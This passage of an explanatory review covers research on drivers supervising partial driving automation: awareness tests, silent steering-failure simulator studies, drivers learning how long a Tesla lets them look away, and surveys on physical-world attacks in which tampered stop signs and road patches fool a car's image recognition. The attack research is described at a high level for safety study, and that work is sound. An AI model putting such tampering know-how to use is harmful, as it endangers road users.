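The claim that automation helps regular users has the least support. Ten of the eleven regular users remembered the bear, but so did eight or nine of the ten unfamiliar drivers who had no automation. The regular users did better than that group mainly at counting the bear's appearances. The study had no regular users who drove with the system off, so there is no way to tell whether the automation helped them or they were simply more observant to begin with. People who buy cars with these systems and use them four days a week may differ from other drivers in many ways. Mueller and colleagues point out that the groups had similar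 driving experience, which rules out only one of those differences. They describe the result as an interaction between familiarity and automation, but establishing one would require the missing group of regular users driving without automation.

The results exclude 12 of the 43 people recruited. Most were excluded for harmless reasons, such as traffic that kept the bear away, but five were excluded because they kept switching the system off when they were supposed to use it. Drivers who distrust a system enough to do that might well be the ones who watch it and the road most carefully.

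The study is therefore weak evidence that SAE Level 2 automation generally makes experienced users more aware. Other research tends to show the opposite. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 studies, reports lower attention and awareness with such systems than in manual driving.

### Where the drivers were looking

Cameras recorded each driver's gaze. While the bear was in view, the drivers who did not recall it looked at the road, including the sides and the mirrors, for about 85 per cent of the time, almost the same as the 86 per cent for drivers who got everything right. But the all-correct drivers spent 12.7 per cent of the time looking at the edges of the scene, compared with 5.7 per cent for those who did not recall the bear, who looked straight ahead more.

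This is consistent with inattentional blindness, but the recordings cannot confirm it. The zone the researchers coded as "forward center" extended to the driver's left, so it probably contained the bear's car for most of each half-minute. A glance into that zone could have landed on the bear or on empty road. A fixed gaze is also ambiguous, because Mueller and colleagues note that drivers stare at the middle of the road both when they are concentrating hard and when their minds wander.

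The journal version of the study, *Bears in our midst* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2022), added that the drivers who remembered the bear better also reported more mind-wandering. This makes the results more puzzling, because one would expect the opposite if boredom caused drivers to miss the bear. Perhaps drivers who found supervising easy had enough spare attention both to notice the bear and to daydream, which would fit the overload account of the vigilance decrement. It is also possible that drivers with better memories reported more of both, since both measures depend on what people remember after an hour's drive.

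### Seeing a bear and catching a fault

The test covers perception, in Endsley's terms, and also memory. The driver does not have to understand what the bear means or predict what it will do. The journal version gives a better description of what the researchers measured. It replaced "situational awareness" in the title with "attending to surprise on-road events" and described the bear as salient but not hazardous.

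Recall can also understate perception, because a driver may see the bear but forget it by the time the researcher asks. SAGAT avoids most of this problem by asking questions mid-drive, but only in a simulator. But a bear of this size would be hard to forget, especially since it appeared three times, for nearly two minutes in total. Forgetting seems a likelier explanation for the 16 drivers who remembered the bear but not how many times it appeared. They may have missed one appearance or remembered two as one.

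The test's larger limitation is that the bear was on another car, and the signs that a driver's own car is going wrong are often much fainter. A driver who overlooks a pink bear for half a minute could plausibly overlook a stopped lorry. But the bear is very easy to spot, so a driver who notices it might still not feel the steering disengage.

Mueller and colleagues favour the explanation that unfamiliar drivers missed the bear because they were busy supervising the car's steering and its distance from the car ahead. If so, the drivers who did worst on the bear were paying the most attention to their own car, and they might have been the quickest to notice it drifting out of its lane. The study cannot show whether this is true because it did not stage a fault in the Mercedes, but a test with both a bear and a small steering fault could.

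### A month with the system

Later field trials followed drivers who were new to a system as they got used to it, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. These trials measured what the drivers did with their hands and eyes, but not what they noticed.

For *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues lent Volvo S90s to 29 people for four weeks each. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Volvo's Pilot Assist on than when they drove unaided. In two of the three groups, this behaviour with Pilot Assist on had increased since the first two weeks. The third group was highly distracted from the start.

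The preprint *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) gives some detail on that third group. Its members spent 22.6 per cent of their motorway driving time, with and without automation combined, on activities such as holding a phone or eating, compared with 13.4 and 11.8 per cent in the other two groups. Their training had stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups' training had stressed its limits. That might explain the difference, but the third group also had newer software and met a different recruitment rule on mileage, so the cause is hard to identify. The recordings date from 2016 to 2019, and the cars from the 2017 model year.

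These findings could be consistent with the bear result, though they seem to point the other way. The regular users in the bear test were driving a borrowed car with cameras on them, and a researcher had just reminded them that they were responsible for the car's behaviour. If familiarity frees attention, they had good reason to give it to the road. On an ordinary commute, drivers may give some of it to their phones instead. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed about 600 regular users, and users of all three systems in the survey reported being more likely to do other things with the automation on. The Volvo trial didn't include the bear test, so we can only guess whether a driver four weeks into it would have missed the bear.

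Drivers also learn how the safeguards work. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) followed 14 newcomers through a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. When sensors in the steering wheel detected no hands, the car displayed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of the automated steering for the rest of the trip. A slight turn of the wheel ended a reminder, even if the driver had not looked up. The researchers recorded 3,858 reminders and 16 lockouts. As the weeks passed, the drivers answered the reminders faster and let fewer of them escalate, but they also looked away from the road more, did more things unrelated to driving, and set off more first-stage reminders. They had learned how long the car would let them look away.

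## Steering failures that give no warning

Researchers mostly stage steering faults in simulators, where a car can leave its lane without hurting anyone. Nobody in the bear test or the month-long trials had to catch a staged fault in their own car's steering. When steering fails without warning, the driver may not notice that the car is off its path, or may notice but steer too late or too gently. Both can end in a lane departure, so researchers can't tell which happened by counting lane departures.

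### Time to lane crossing

Time to lane crossing is how long a car will take to reach the edge of its lane if nobody changes its course. For a steady drift it is

*T* = *d* / *u*

where *d* is the distance to the line and *u* is the sideways speed. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane, so that its wheels are 0.9 metres from the line on either side, and it starts to drift at 0.3 metres per second. It will touch the line after 3 seconds. A driver who starts to steer after 2 seconds has let the car move 0.6 metres and has a margin of 1 second, or 0.3 metres.

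A slower drift leaves the driver more time to react but is harder to see. At 100 km/h, a car that drifts at 0.1 metres per second points only 0.2 degrees away from the direction of the lane. It takes 9 seconds to reach the line, and after two seconds it has moved 20 centimetres, about as much as a car wanders in ordinary driving. A car that drifts at 0.9 metres per second points almost two degrees away and soon looks wrong, but its wheels touch the line after only one second.

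The fast drift also takes more room to stop. While the steering cancels a sideways speed *u*, the car moves a further *u*²/2*a* sideways, where *a* is the sideways acceleration. At 2 metres per second squared, the slow drift stops within 3 millimetres, while the fast one takes 20 centimetres. If the driver of the fast car starts to steer after 0.8 seconds, only 18 centimetres are left before the line, so the car still crosses it.

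In a bend, a car that stops turning runs straight on while the lane curves away from it, so its sideways speed grows from zero. For a bend of radius *R* and a speed *v*, the time to lane crossing is roughly

*T* = √(2*Rd*) / *v*

### Twenty-eight failures in a simulated bend

*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) measured how drivers respond across a wide range of these times. The participants were 20 staff and students at the University of Leeds, 17 of whom had a driving licence. They sat at a steering wheel in front of a large screen, in a simulator that did not move and made no engine or road noise.

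Each trial lasted 15 seconds. The car drove itself at 8 metres per second (about 18 miles per hour) along a road 3 metres wide that soon entered a bend with a radius of 80 metres. Between 5 and 9 seconds into the trial, the computer added a small constant error to the car's turning rate, and the car began to drift towards the edge. A real car might drift like this if it followed the wrong line, as in the barrier example. The drivers rested their hands loosely on the steering wheel, which turned with the car, and took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

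The 28 failures ranged from one in which the car stopped turning altogether and would have reached the edge in 2.23 seconds to one in which it would have taken 19.5 seconds, longer than the trial. Four came up repeatedly, and the researchers mixed in the other 24 so that drivers could not learn what to expect. Each driver completed 96 trials with no other task and another 96 with a listening task that occupied their mind but left their eyes free. In that task, they heard a stream of letters, pressed a button at certain ones and kept count of them.

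The researchers treated the car as a single point, so "lane crossing" meant the moment its centre reached the edge. Without the letters, the average margin left at takeover was, in seconds,

*M* = 0.33 + 0.36*T*

and the response time was whatever remained of *T*. For the four repeated failures, this line gives the following averages.

| Time to lane crossing when the failure began | Response time | Margin left |
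|---|---|---|
| 2.23 s | 1.10 s | 1.13 s |
| 4.68 s | 2.67 s | 2.01 s |
| 7.12 s | 4.23 s | 2.89 s |
| 9.55 s | 5.78 s | 3.77 s |

For every extra second drivers had to respond to the failure, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond and kept 0.36 seconds as margin, so neither their delay nor their margin was fixed. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers accumulate the visible error over time and act when the total is large enough. If so, drivers would respond slowly to a gentle drift because the error accumulates slowly.

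Responses to gentle drifts also varied more. When the same driver faced the same failure repeatedly, the margin typically varied by about 0.2 seconds in the harshest case and 0.7 seconds when the car needed 9.55 seconds to reach the edge. About 61 per cent of the variation in the model's predictions came from differences between the same person's responses, and 35 per cent from differences between people. A carmaker could not solve the problem by screening out slow drivers, because a driver who is quick one time may be slow the next.

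Listening for letters reduced the margin by about a tenth of a second. It also made drivers turn the wheel about 12 per cent less for the same margin. This matters most in a harsh failure, because the turn required grows steeply as the margin shrinks. On this simulator, drivers typically turned the wheel by 20 degrees with 2 seconds left, 36 degrees with 1 second left and 64 degrees with half a second left.

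### Misses, false alarms and late corrections

Drivers left the road in only 9 of about 3,600 trials. In all nine, the driver had already taken over but failed to correct the steering, with an average margin of 0.56 seconds when they pulled the paddle.

The experiment is less informative about failures to notice. Drivers took over before the end in 86 per cent of the trials that Mole and colleagues analysed. In the rest, the car drifted so slowly that the 15 seconds ran out first, and it is unclear whether the driver had missed the drift or had seen it and was waiting. The researchers discarded a further 2.5 per cent of trials, in which drivers took over before anything had gone wrong. These were false alarms of a sort, but there were no fault-free trials to compare them with. Because every trial contained a failure, even if some were negligible, a driver who took over on a hunch late in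 a trial was bound to be right.

Mole and colleagues used their statistical model to simulate new drivers and estimate what would happen on real roads. They counted a lane departure whenever the margin fell below half a second. With 2 seconds to lane crossing, the model predicted departures in 1.3 per cent of failures, or 4.4 per cent when the driver was also listening for letters. For drifts that would take more than 4 seconds to cross the lane boundary, it predicted about 0.5 and 1.5 per cent.

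They then considered two bends that meet British design standards, in each of which the car stops turning and runs straight on. The rural road has a radius of 500 metres and a lane 3.65 metres wide, so the centre of the car is 1.825 metres from the line. At 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres per second,

*T* = √(2 × 500 × 1.825) / 26.8 = 1.6 seconds

The motorway bend, with a radius of 2,000 metres and a speed of 70 miles per hour, allows 2.7 seconds.

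Mole and colleagues regard their predictions as a best case. The drivers knew that something would go wrong within seconds and had practised the response dozens of times, with no traffic and nothing else to look at. Other research on takeover requests suggests that drivers who have never experienced one respond about a second later than those who have. If the same delay applies to silent failures, the model predicts that more than 75 per cent of failures in the two bends would take the car out of its lane.

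The 75 per cent figure is hypothetical, because its extra second comes from announced takeovers. The rural bend is also harsher than anything the drivers faced in the simulator, where they drove at less than a third of the speed. On the other hand, treating the car as a point overstates the time a driver has. The wheels of a car 1.8 metres wide would reach the line on the rural bend after 1.1 seconds, half a second before its centre did. A real driver would feel the car stop turning, though, which might speed up the response. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but the result is clearly sensitive to delay because the driver has so little time to respond.

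### Eyes off the road

In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) used non-driving-related tasks (NDRTs) to give drivers a reason to look away. Thirty drivers sat in a real car body inside a moving simulator and supervised SAE Level 2 automation on a motorway at 70 miles per hour, with their hands off the wheel. The automation switched itself off twelve times per driver, half on straight stretches and half in gentle bends. Each time, a symbol on the dashboard changed and the steering wheel shifted by 0.2 degrees, but no warning sounded.

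In one drive, the participants had to read aloud words on roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road. In the other, they also had to find and touch upward-pointing arrows on a screen in the centre console, with a score to beat. In the ten seconds before a failure, 75 per cent of their fixations were on the road with the signs alone, and 34 per cent with the arrows as well.

The drivers eventually responded to all 360 failures, taking an average of 1.49 seconds with the signs alone and 2.18 seconds with the arrows. The results section appears to swap these averages, but according to both the abstract and the conclusions, the arrows slowed drivers' responses. The centre of the car strayed into another lane 50 times, 35 of them in the drives with the arrows.

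Drivers noticed steering failures sooner in bends than on straights but had more trouble correcting them. They took 1.52 seconds to respond in bends, where the car visibly failed to follow the road, and 2.41 seconds on straights. Yet 32 of the 50 lane excursions happened in bends, probably because drivers there had to turn a car that was heading out of its lane, while on a straight they often needed only to hold it steady.

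The count includes any excursion before the driver switched the automation back on, so some of the 50 may have resulted from clumsy steering well after a prompt response. Fifteen of the 50 occurred when drivers had only the signs to read and were looking mostly at the road.

The drivers also looked at the dashboard more after a failure. When they had only the signs to read, the dashboard's share of their fixations rose from 19 per cent before the failure to a third in the first two seconds after it. They were presumably checking whether the automation was still on, but the car keeps drifting while they look. A more informative display might shorten that check.

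Louw and colleagues told drivers that the automation would fail without warning, but also that they did not need to watch for failures. Response times fell from 2.21 seconds for the first failure to 1.57 seconds for the third as drivers learned to anticipate failures. Responses to the earliest failures are therefore a better guide to real driving, although even those failures were not a complete surprise because drivers had been told they would happen.

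Email can keep drivers' eyes off the road for longer. In a simulator experiment reported in *Silent failure detection in partial automation as a function of visual attentiveness* (Schwarz, Gaspar and colleagues, 2023), drivers answered email on a phone while SAE Level 2 automation drove through congested traffic. The automation then failed silently with a hazard ahead. The three drivers who took longest to look up hit the hazard before they could take back control.

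These three drivers had lost the time they needed to react before they could have noticed anything. The researchers had modelled each driver's glance pattern and used it to predict how soon the driver would next look at the road. The actual times fell within the predicted range, as would be expected if the failure itself did nothing to draw the drivers' eyes from the phone. If that is right, whether a driver caught the failure depended partly on when it happened in their cycle of reading and glancing up. The crashes do not show how well the drivers would have understood the hazard, or steered around it, if they had looked up a second earlier.

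### A bend the car could not hold

The drivers in the experiment by Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, had no phone and no arrows. The researchers wanted to know what a court can reasonably expect of a driver whose car misbehaves. They began by driving real cars with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot along a winding country road, and found that both could run wide in tight bends, because regulations limit the sideways acceleration that such systems may use to 3 metres per second squared. At that limit, the highest speed at which a car can follow a bend of radius 190 metres is

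*v* = √(3 × 190) = 23.9 metres per second

or 86 km/h. A car going faster than that drifts outwards, into the oncoming lane if the bend is to the right.

The researchers recreated such a bend in a simulator with a moving platform. The 32 participants rode through almost nine kilometres of faultless automated driving before reaching it. When the car crossed the centre line, an oncoming vehicle was 140 metres away and would arrive in 2.75 seconds. A takeover warning appeared about a third of a second after the crossing, somewhat sooner than in the real cars.

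One participant, who distrusted such systems, steered through the bend by hand. The other 31 crossed into the oncoming lane, where they spent 1.91 seconds on average and covered 40 metres. They returned to their own lane about 0.8 seconds before the oncoming vehicle would have reached them.

Paula and colleagues used video to divide the drivers' response into stages. After the car touched the centre line, drivers took an average of 0.37 seconds to start moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to get them onto the wheel and begin steering, and another 0.65 seconds to reach their maximum steering angle. Drivers who are already steering do not need the 0.44 seconds. Of the 31 drivers, 29 had their hands on or between their knees, as the system allowed them to keep their hands off the wheel for up to 15 seconds at a time.

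All the drivers said afterwards that they had recognised the problem from the car's position near or on the line, and none had relied on the warning. They noticed quickly once the car reached the line, but corrected too late to stay in their lane. Paula and colleagues conclude that leaving the lane was unavoidable, which seems too strong. They started timing when the car reached the line, but it had been moving towards the line before that, and a driver who knew about the system's limit could have taken the wheel before the bend. Nobody with the automation on did so in the experiment. Half of the participants had experience of driver assistance and had read a sheet, based on the manufacturers' manuals, about the system's limits. They travelled 39.8 metres in the wrong lane and the others 40.8 metres, so the sheet had no measurable effect on what Endsley calls projection.

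The same 32 people had even less trouble noticing a failure in which the car braked needlessly. The car mistook a vehicle in a turning lane for an obstacle, sounded a false collision warning and braked hard, with a lorry behind it. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator. Thirty people said they had realised that they needed to intervene, but only seven pressed the accelerator before the car stopped. Another seven pressed the brake, nine rested a foot on the accelerator without pressing it, and nine did not move their foot at all.

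Drivers had enough time to override the braking, since a car slowing at the system's rate of 5 metres per second squared takes over five seconds to stop from 100 km/h. But a driver who does so must be confident that the road ahead is clear, and pressing the accelerator in an apparent emergency goes against years of habit. The nine who hovered over the pedal may have suspected a false alarm without being sure enough to act. Here too, those who had read the instructions did no better.

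### Missed failures at walking pace

Drivers miss some failures even at low speed, which suggests that shortage of time is not the whole problem. In *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016) tested 24 drivers on a simulated town road with twelve sets of traffic lights. In two of the four drives, the automation controlled both steering and speed, either near junctions only or throughout. At two of the red lights, it slowed the car to 11 km/h as usual, then switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction, without any input from the driver and without warning. Unless the driver braked, the car rolled through the red light.

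At 11 km/h, the car took between 4 and 6.5 seconds to reach the junction, and gentle braking would have stopped it within 1.6 metres. Even so, ten of the 24 drivers ran at least one of the two lights when the automation worked only near junctions, and eight ran a red light when it worked throughout. When the same people drove the whole route themselves, four ran a red light, although they could then have run any red light on the route.

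The correction was easy, so the drivers who failed to make it almost certainly had not noticed that the automation was no longer working, or had not understood that the car was not going to stop. The system's normal behaviour may have contributed. At other red lights it slowed to 3 km/h without stopping completely, so a car rolling slowly towards a junction would not have looked unusual. De Winter and colleagues had warned the drivers that the automation might fail at any time, but several complained afterwards that they could not tell whether it was on.

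The same drivers did well when the event was conspicuous. Each drive also included a pedestrian or a dog that walked into the road, and there was only one collision in 96 encounters. In a second experiment, 27 drivers braked within about a second, on average, of a large stop sign appearing on the screen. They also had to react when the car in front braked hard, and all five collisions happened when their own car controlled its speed and the driver steered. Drivers in that condition took 1.29 seconds to brake, compared with 1.01 seconds when the car had been controlling both speed and steering. Nobody crashed in the latter condition, even though the gap to the car in front was slightly shorter. With a gap of little over 20 metres, a delay of a few tenths of a second may have been enough to make drivers brake too late.

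### Steering towards a motorcycle

Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel and share the steering with the car might catch a silent failure sooner. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a paper from Delft University of Technology, reports an experiment that tested this by having the car steer into the path of a motorcycle. The experiment also examined whether drivers' sense of control matches what they do. "Meaningful human control" is the principle that people should remain in control of an automated system and responsible for its actions.

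The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual reality headsets and held a motorised steering wheel. The car kept to 50 km/h and they could not use the pedals, so they could avoid a collision only by steering. On a country road with oncoming traffic, the car repeatedly moved into the opposite lane to overtake slower vehicles. Once in each automated drive, it steered across a motorcyclist's path as if it had not detected the rider. Each person completed one drive without automation and eight with it, for a total of 192 silent failures.

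In half of the automated drives, the driver and the automation applied force to the wheel at the same time, and the car followed the combined force. This is called haptic shared control. In the other half, only one of them steered at a time, which is called traded control. A light push on the wheel switched the automation off, and it gradually returned once the driver had eased off for a second.

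Drivers reacted much sooner when they shared the steering, by about 1.3 standard deviations. They also applied less peak force, and their shortest time to collision with the motorcycle was longer, though only by about a third of a standard deviation.

The researchers do not report how many drivers intervened in time or how many hit the motorcycle, so there is no detection rate for either mode. They also defined the driver's reaction differently in the two modes. With shared steering, the reaction began when the driver's force on the wheel started to oppose the car's. With traded steering, it began when the driver's push disengaged the automation. A driver who is already steering towards a gap will oppose a car that pulls the other way, whether or not they have realised that anything is wrong. Part of the faster reaction may therefore come from having firm hands on the wheel. This still improves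 safety by helping drivers correct the car, but it is little evidence that they noticed the failure any earlier. They also had less to discover than a driver on a real road, because the researchers had told them that the system might misjudge objects, and every drive included one failure.

After each drive, the participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 10. They tended to give higher ratings for control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust when they had shared the steering. In written comments, some complained that traded control took over abruptly and that they had to readjust afterwards. Others disliked feeling the car push against them, which happened in both modes.

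The ratings matched the drivers' behaviour poorly. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between ratings and measurements, but confirmed only that the more the driver and the car steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car had understood their intentions. In every drive, the car was following a path recorded in advance and did not interpret the driver's intentions.

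Drivers who reacted more slowly felt more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One possible reason is that drivers who feel in control become complacent and respond late. The researchers doubt this, because drivers who shared the steering felt more in control and also reacted sooner. But their analysis had already accounted for the difference between the two modes, so complacency could still explain the pattern within each mode. The researchers suggest instead that a late reaction requires a bigger turn of the wheel, which makes drivers feel more in control. The result may also be due to chance. Even if none of the 15 relationships existed, there would be roughly a one in five chance of finding at least one result this strong.

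Participants rated their own responsibility highly in both modes. The researchers suggest that telling people they are responsible was enough to make them feel it, even when the system made the job harder. In the comments, one driver reported feeling less responsible when the car forced certain moves through the wheel, and another when their hands had nothing to do.

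## Tampered signs and roads: mistaking the cause of abnormal driving

A driver can notice that an automated car is driving abnormally and still be wrong about the reason. Security researchers have shown that altering a road sign or a stretch of road can make a car's image-recognition software misread it, even though a person can still read it. The car may then run a stop sign or leave its lane without warning.

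Zhang, Chen and Xiong (2023), in *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks*, asked 100 licensed car owners in the United States how they interpreted such cases. Of these, 88 had never driven an automated car. The researchers did not tell them about the tampering.

### Four pictures

In the first main part of the online survey, each participant saw pictures of a normal stop sign, an altered one, a clean local road and the same road with a dirty patch. They rated four statements about each picture from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). For the signs, the first two statements were that the picture showed a stop sign and that the AI in current automated cars would recognise it. For the roads, they were that the picture showed the lane lines clearly and that the AI would recognise them. The other two statements were that a human driver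 would drive there safely and that the AI would.

Participants gave the altered pictures much lower ratings, so they had perceived the difference. They also rated the AI below human drivers. The size of each effect can be expressed as partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. For this survey it is

*η*² = *F* / (*F* + 99)

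where *F* is the published test statistic. For the recognition ratings, the alteration gives 336.34 / 435.34 = 0.77, and the difference between person and AI gives 0.27. For the driving ratings, the figures are 0.74 and 0.53. Participants therefore seem to have drawn a sharper line between people and cars when they rated driving than when they rated seeing, as if the car had nearly human eyesight but less skill at the wheel.

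Participants' average ratings of the AI were above 4, the midpoint of the scale, even for the altered pictures. Participants doubted the AI more at the altered stop sign than on the altered road, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that people overestimated the car most on the road. In their conference slides, they suggest that the public may have heard about research on stop signs.

The recognition ratings only weakly support the contrast between sign and road. Participants rated whether the picture showed the lane lines "clearly", but for the AI they rated whether it would "detect" them. Someone who can find a line under dirt may not call it clear, which would lower their own rating but not the AI's. The driving statements avoid this problem, and the paper reports the same pattern in those ratings, although the slides describe the gap between human and AI as larger on the dirty road. The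 ratings also measure agreement, not probability. Someone who answers 5 out of 7 mildly agrees that the car will cope, but might still be ready to brake.

### Black ice and an overrun stop sign

Each participant then watched a video of one of two simulated drives, about 11 seconds long, and imagined supervising the car. Forty-three people saw the car reach a dirty patch, swerve left and hit an oncoming truck. The other 57 saw it fail to recognise an altered stop sign and run it, without a collision. The researchers asked what had happened and sorted the answers into themes, and one answer could include several.

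| Video | What viewers mentioned | Viewers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve | An AI malfunction, error or confusion | 28 | 65% |
| Swerve | The condition of the road | 24 | 56% |
| Swerve | The collision | 22 | 51% |
| Swerve | The AI misreading the lane lines | 19 | 44% |
| Stop sign | The car or the AI stopping at the sign | 54 | 95% |
| Stop sign | The AI not stopping, or a human intervening | 13 | 23% |
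| Stop sign | Something wrong with the sign | 3 | 5% |

Several people who watched the car swerve thought the dark patch on the road was ice or water. One wrote that it "could have been a patch of black ice" that sent the car into the other lane. This would mean the tyres lost their grip, but in fact the car's software steered it there. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mistake to ordinary driving experience, in which a car that slides off course on a dark patch has usually hit something slippery.

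The 19 viewers who blamed the lane detection identified the immediate cause correctly and missed only that someone had placed the patch on purpose. Their mistake is understandable, because the patch looked like dirt, the video showed no culprit, and few drivers will ever encounter a sabotaged road. It also seems a much smaller error than mistaking a steering fault for a skid.

The video may also have made ice seem a more plausible explanation than it would in a car. In many automated cars, the steering wheel turns with the automation, so a supervising driver with a hand on it could feel the car steer left. On ice, the car slides in a direction that does not match the wheel's position. Viewers at a computer could feel neither the steering wheel nor the tyres.

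Most people who watched the stop-sign video thought the car had stopped properly, so they did not diagnose a problem at all. The two largest themes add up to 67 mentions among 57 people, so at least ten answers must have included both. One of these was presumably from the viewer who wrote that the AI had ignored the sign and the human had to stop the car. Zhang and colleagues suggest that human drivers overshoot stop signs so often that viewers did not see a violation. They add that the size and angle of the sign in the video may have hidden the alteration. If so, some viewers did not notice the tampering, and we cannot tell from their answers whether they would have understood it if they had. One of the few who did notice called the sign "possibly vandalized".

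The researchers also asked what information would help a driver. Of the 57 people who had watched the stop-sign video, 25 gave answers suggesting that they did not see why anyone would need to take over, even though the question, as printed in the paper's appendix, referred to a "STOP sign violation".

Viewers of each video rated an intentional attack as an unlikely cause. Those who saw the swerve were more inclined to take over and to call the event an accident, and their trust in automated driving fell. But only their video ended in a crash, so the survey cannot separate the effect of the altered road from the effect of watching a collision.

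Zhang and colleagues designed the survey around SAE Level 3 but told participants to supervise the car, which is the driver's duty at Level 2. The paper mentions no takeover request in either video. At Level 3, the user would have had no duty to catch either error before it happened.

### Expecting a camera to see like a person

A person recognises a stop sign by its colour, shape, lettering and place at a junction, and easily ignores a sticker or some mud. Image-recognition software learns from examples which patterns go with which sign, and these may not be the features people use. Such software can cope with random noise in a picture and still fail on a change designed to mislead it. Garcia, Mishler and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, described the reason for this contrast as an open question. Because of this contrast,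 a driver who has watched a car handle many dirty signs has learned little about how it will handle a tampered one.

Garcia and colleagues asked 205 students to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they and "current AI technology" would recognise a stop sign. The students rated their own recognition at 4.96 for a normal sign and 4.92 for an altered one, and the AI's at 4.50 and 4.15. Other researchers had designed the alteration, and in their tests the software failed to recognise the sign every time.

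A later survey of more kinds of sign shows more clearly where such optimism comes from. *Human Perception of AI Capabilities at Classifying Perturbed Roadway Signs* (Garcia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 166 drivers who rated pictures of 11 types of road sign on a seven-point scale. Each picture appeared in four versions: normal, with an almost invisible alteration, with a visible alteration, and with its pixels scrambled until it was unreadable. The average ratings, for the participants themselves and the AI combined, were as follows.

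| Version of the sign | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6.16 |
| Almost invisible alteration | 6.16 |
| Visible alteration | 6.15 |
| Scrambled | 2.54 |

Participants expected the AI to succeed or fail where they would themselves. They did not rate it highly on the scrambled signs, as they would have if they had believed that AI recognises everything. Across all versions, they rated themselves at 5.33 and the AI at 5.18, and the gap did not vary detectably between versions.

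Participants also rated signs they considered important for safety as easier for both themselves and the AI to recognise. Garcia and colleagues suggest that people may expect the AI to concentrate harder on a stop sign than on a roundabout sign, as a careful driver would. The software does not rank signs in this way. Another explanation they mention is that people see the important signs more often.

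In the 2022 survey, the alteration lowered the students' rating of the AI by 0.35 points and their rating of themselves by only 0.04, so they suspected it would affect a machine more. Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference in their driving ratings. People seem to imagine the car as a person with slightly weaker eyesight, who finds a defaced sign harder to read but usually manages.

The 2025 survey may not have measured what people believe about machines. It took 55 minutes on average and gave each person 176 near-identical statements, so participants may have settled into rating how legible the sign was, whichever "agent" the statement named. Their low ratings for scrambled signs show that they were paying attention, but not that they were thinking about machines. The surveys also asked about "current" AI without naming a car, while the total failure on the visibly altered signs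 came from particular software in earlier research. If newer cars cope better, the participants were less wrong about the outcome than the researchers assume, although they would still have been judging the car by their own eyesight.

Endsley classifies this as a wrong mental model, which is an error of comprehension. It also causes errors of projection, because a driver who thinks the car has recognised the sign will expect it to stop.

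### When the diagnosis matters

If the car is heading for a truck, the driver should take over and get it back into its lane, whether the cause is ice, worn paint, a software fault or sabotage. A driver who stops to work out the cause first loses time.

The diagnosis may still affect how the driver takes over. Someone who wrongly believes the road is icy has reason to steer gently and keep off the brake, although the dry road would allow a firm correction. They may also switch the automation back on once the road looks dry, whereas a driver who blames the lane detection has reason to leave it off until the markings improve. Whether someone put the patch there deliberately affects whether the driver calls the police or the highway authority afterwards, but not how they should steer. Reporting the patch matters in either case because the next car with the same software may swerve in the same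 place.

An early diagnosis is more useful at a stop sign, because the car's error is failing to brake. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Avara*, put 89 drivers into a virtual-reality car that approached stop signs at 13.4 metres per second (30 miles per hour) and could brake at 10 metres per second squared. The car could stop within 9 metres, so a driver who waited to see whether it would brake might have had only two-thirds of a second left before the line.

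The car stopped at a normal sign and then at a dirty one. The researchers had altered the third sign, and the car ran it unless the driver took over. Afterwards, 64 per cent of the drivers correctly said that the car had behaved abnormally only at the third junction, but just 42 per cent had taken over there. Some drivers may have noticed the problem only as the car ran the sign, so the difference does not show that they saw it in time and did nothing.

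Participants had also just watched the car respond correctly to a dirty sign, which could only have strengthened their belief that it read signs as they did. In a pilot of the experiment, participants often began to brake when they saw a red shape in the distance, then paid the sign little attention as they got closer. Braking was the right response and required no knowledge of tampering, but people who recognise a sign that quickly have no reason to inspect it for marks that might cause a camera system to misread it.

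Ma and colleagues then gave the drivers a short lesson on tampering, using examples that did not appear in the drives, and had them repeat the route. This time 84 per cent identified the abnormal behaviour and 64 per cent took over. Some of those who still failed had encountered alterations that were hard to spot, and one had noticed a mark on the sign but thought it was normal.

The lesson may explain only part of the improvement. No comparison group repeated the drive without it, and the drivers who had not taken over the first time had already seen the car run the third sign. In an earlier pilot, where the car ran the second sign instead, many participants were surprised and became more cautious at the next junction, apparently because seeing one failure had corrected their expectations without any teaching. The takeover rates are also a little uncertain, because the paper elsewhere gives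 rates of 52 to 81 per cent for four of the five kinds of alteration, which are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 42 per cent.

### Asking the car to explain itself

Many participants in the 2023 survey wanted the car to tell them what was wrong. Of the 43 people who had watched the swerve, 34 wanted an alert, 20 wanted the reasons for the car's decisions, 18 wanted an explanation of its errors and 11 wanted a request to take over. Of the 57 who had watched the stop-sign video, 20 wanted the car to point out the stop sign, the most common request in that group.

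One of them wanted the AI to say that it was "having trouble telling if there is a stop sign". People who struggle to read a defaced sign usually know they are unsure, but software may misread a tampered sign with high confidence, in which case it would have no uncertainty to report. The request, like the high ratings, seems to come from assuming that the car sees as a person does.

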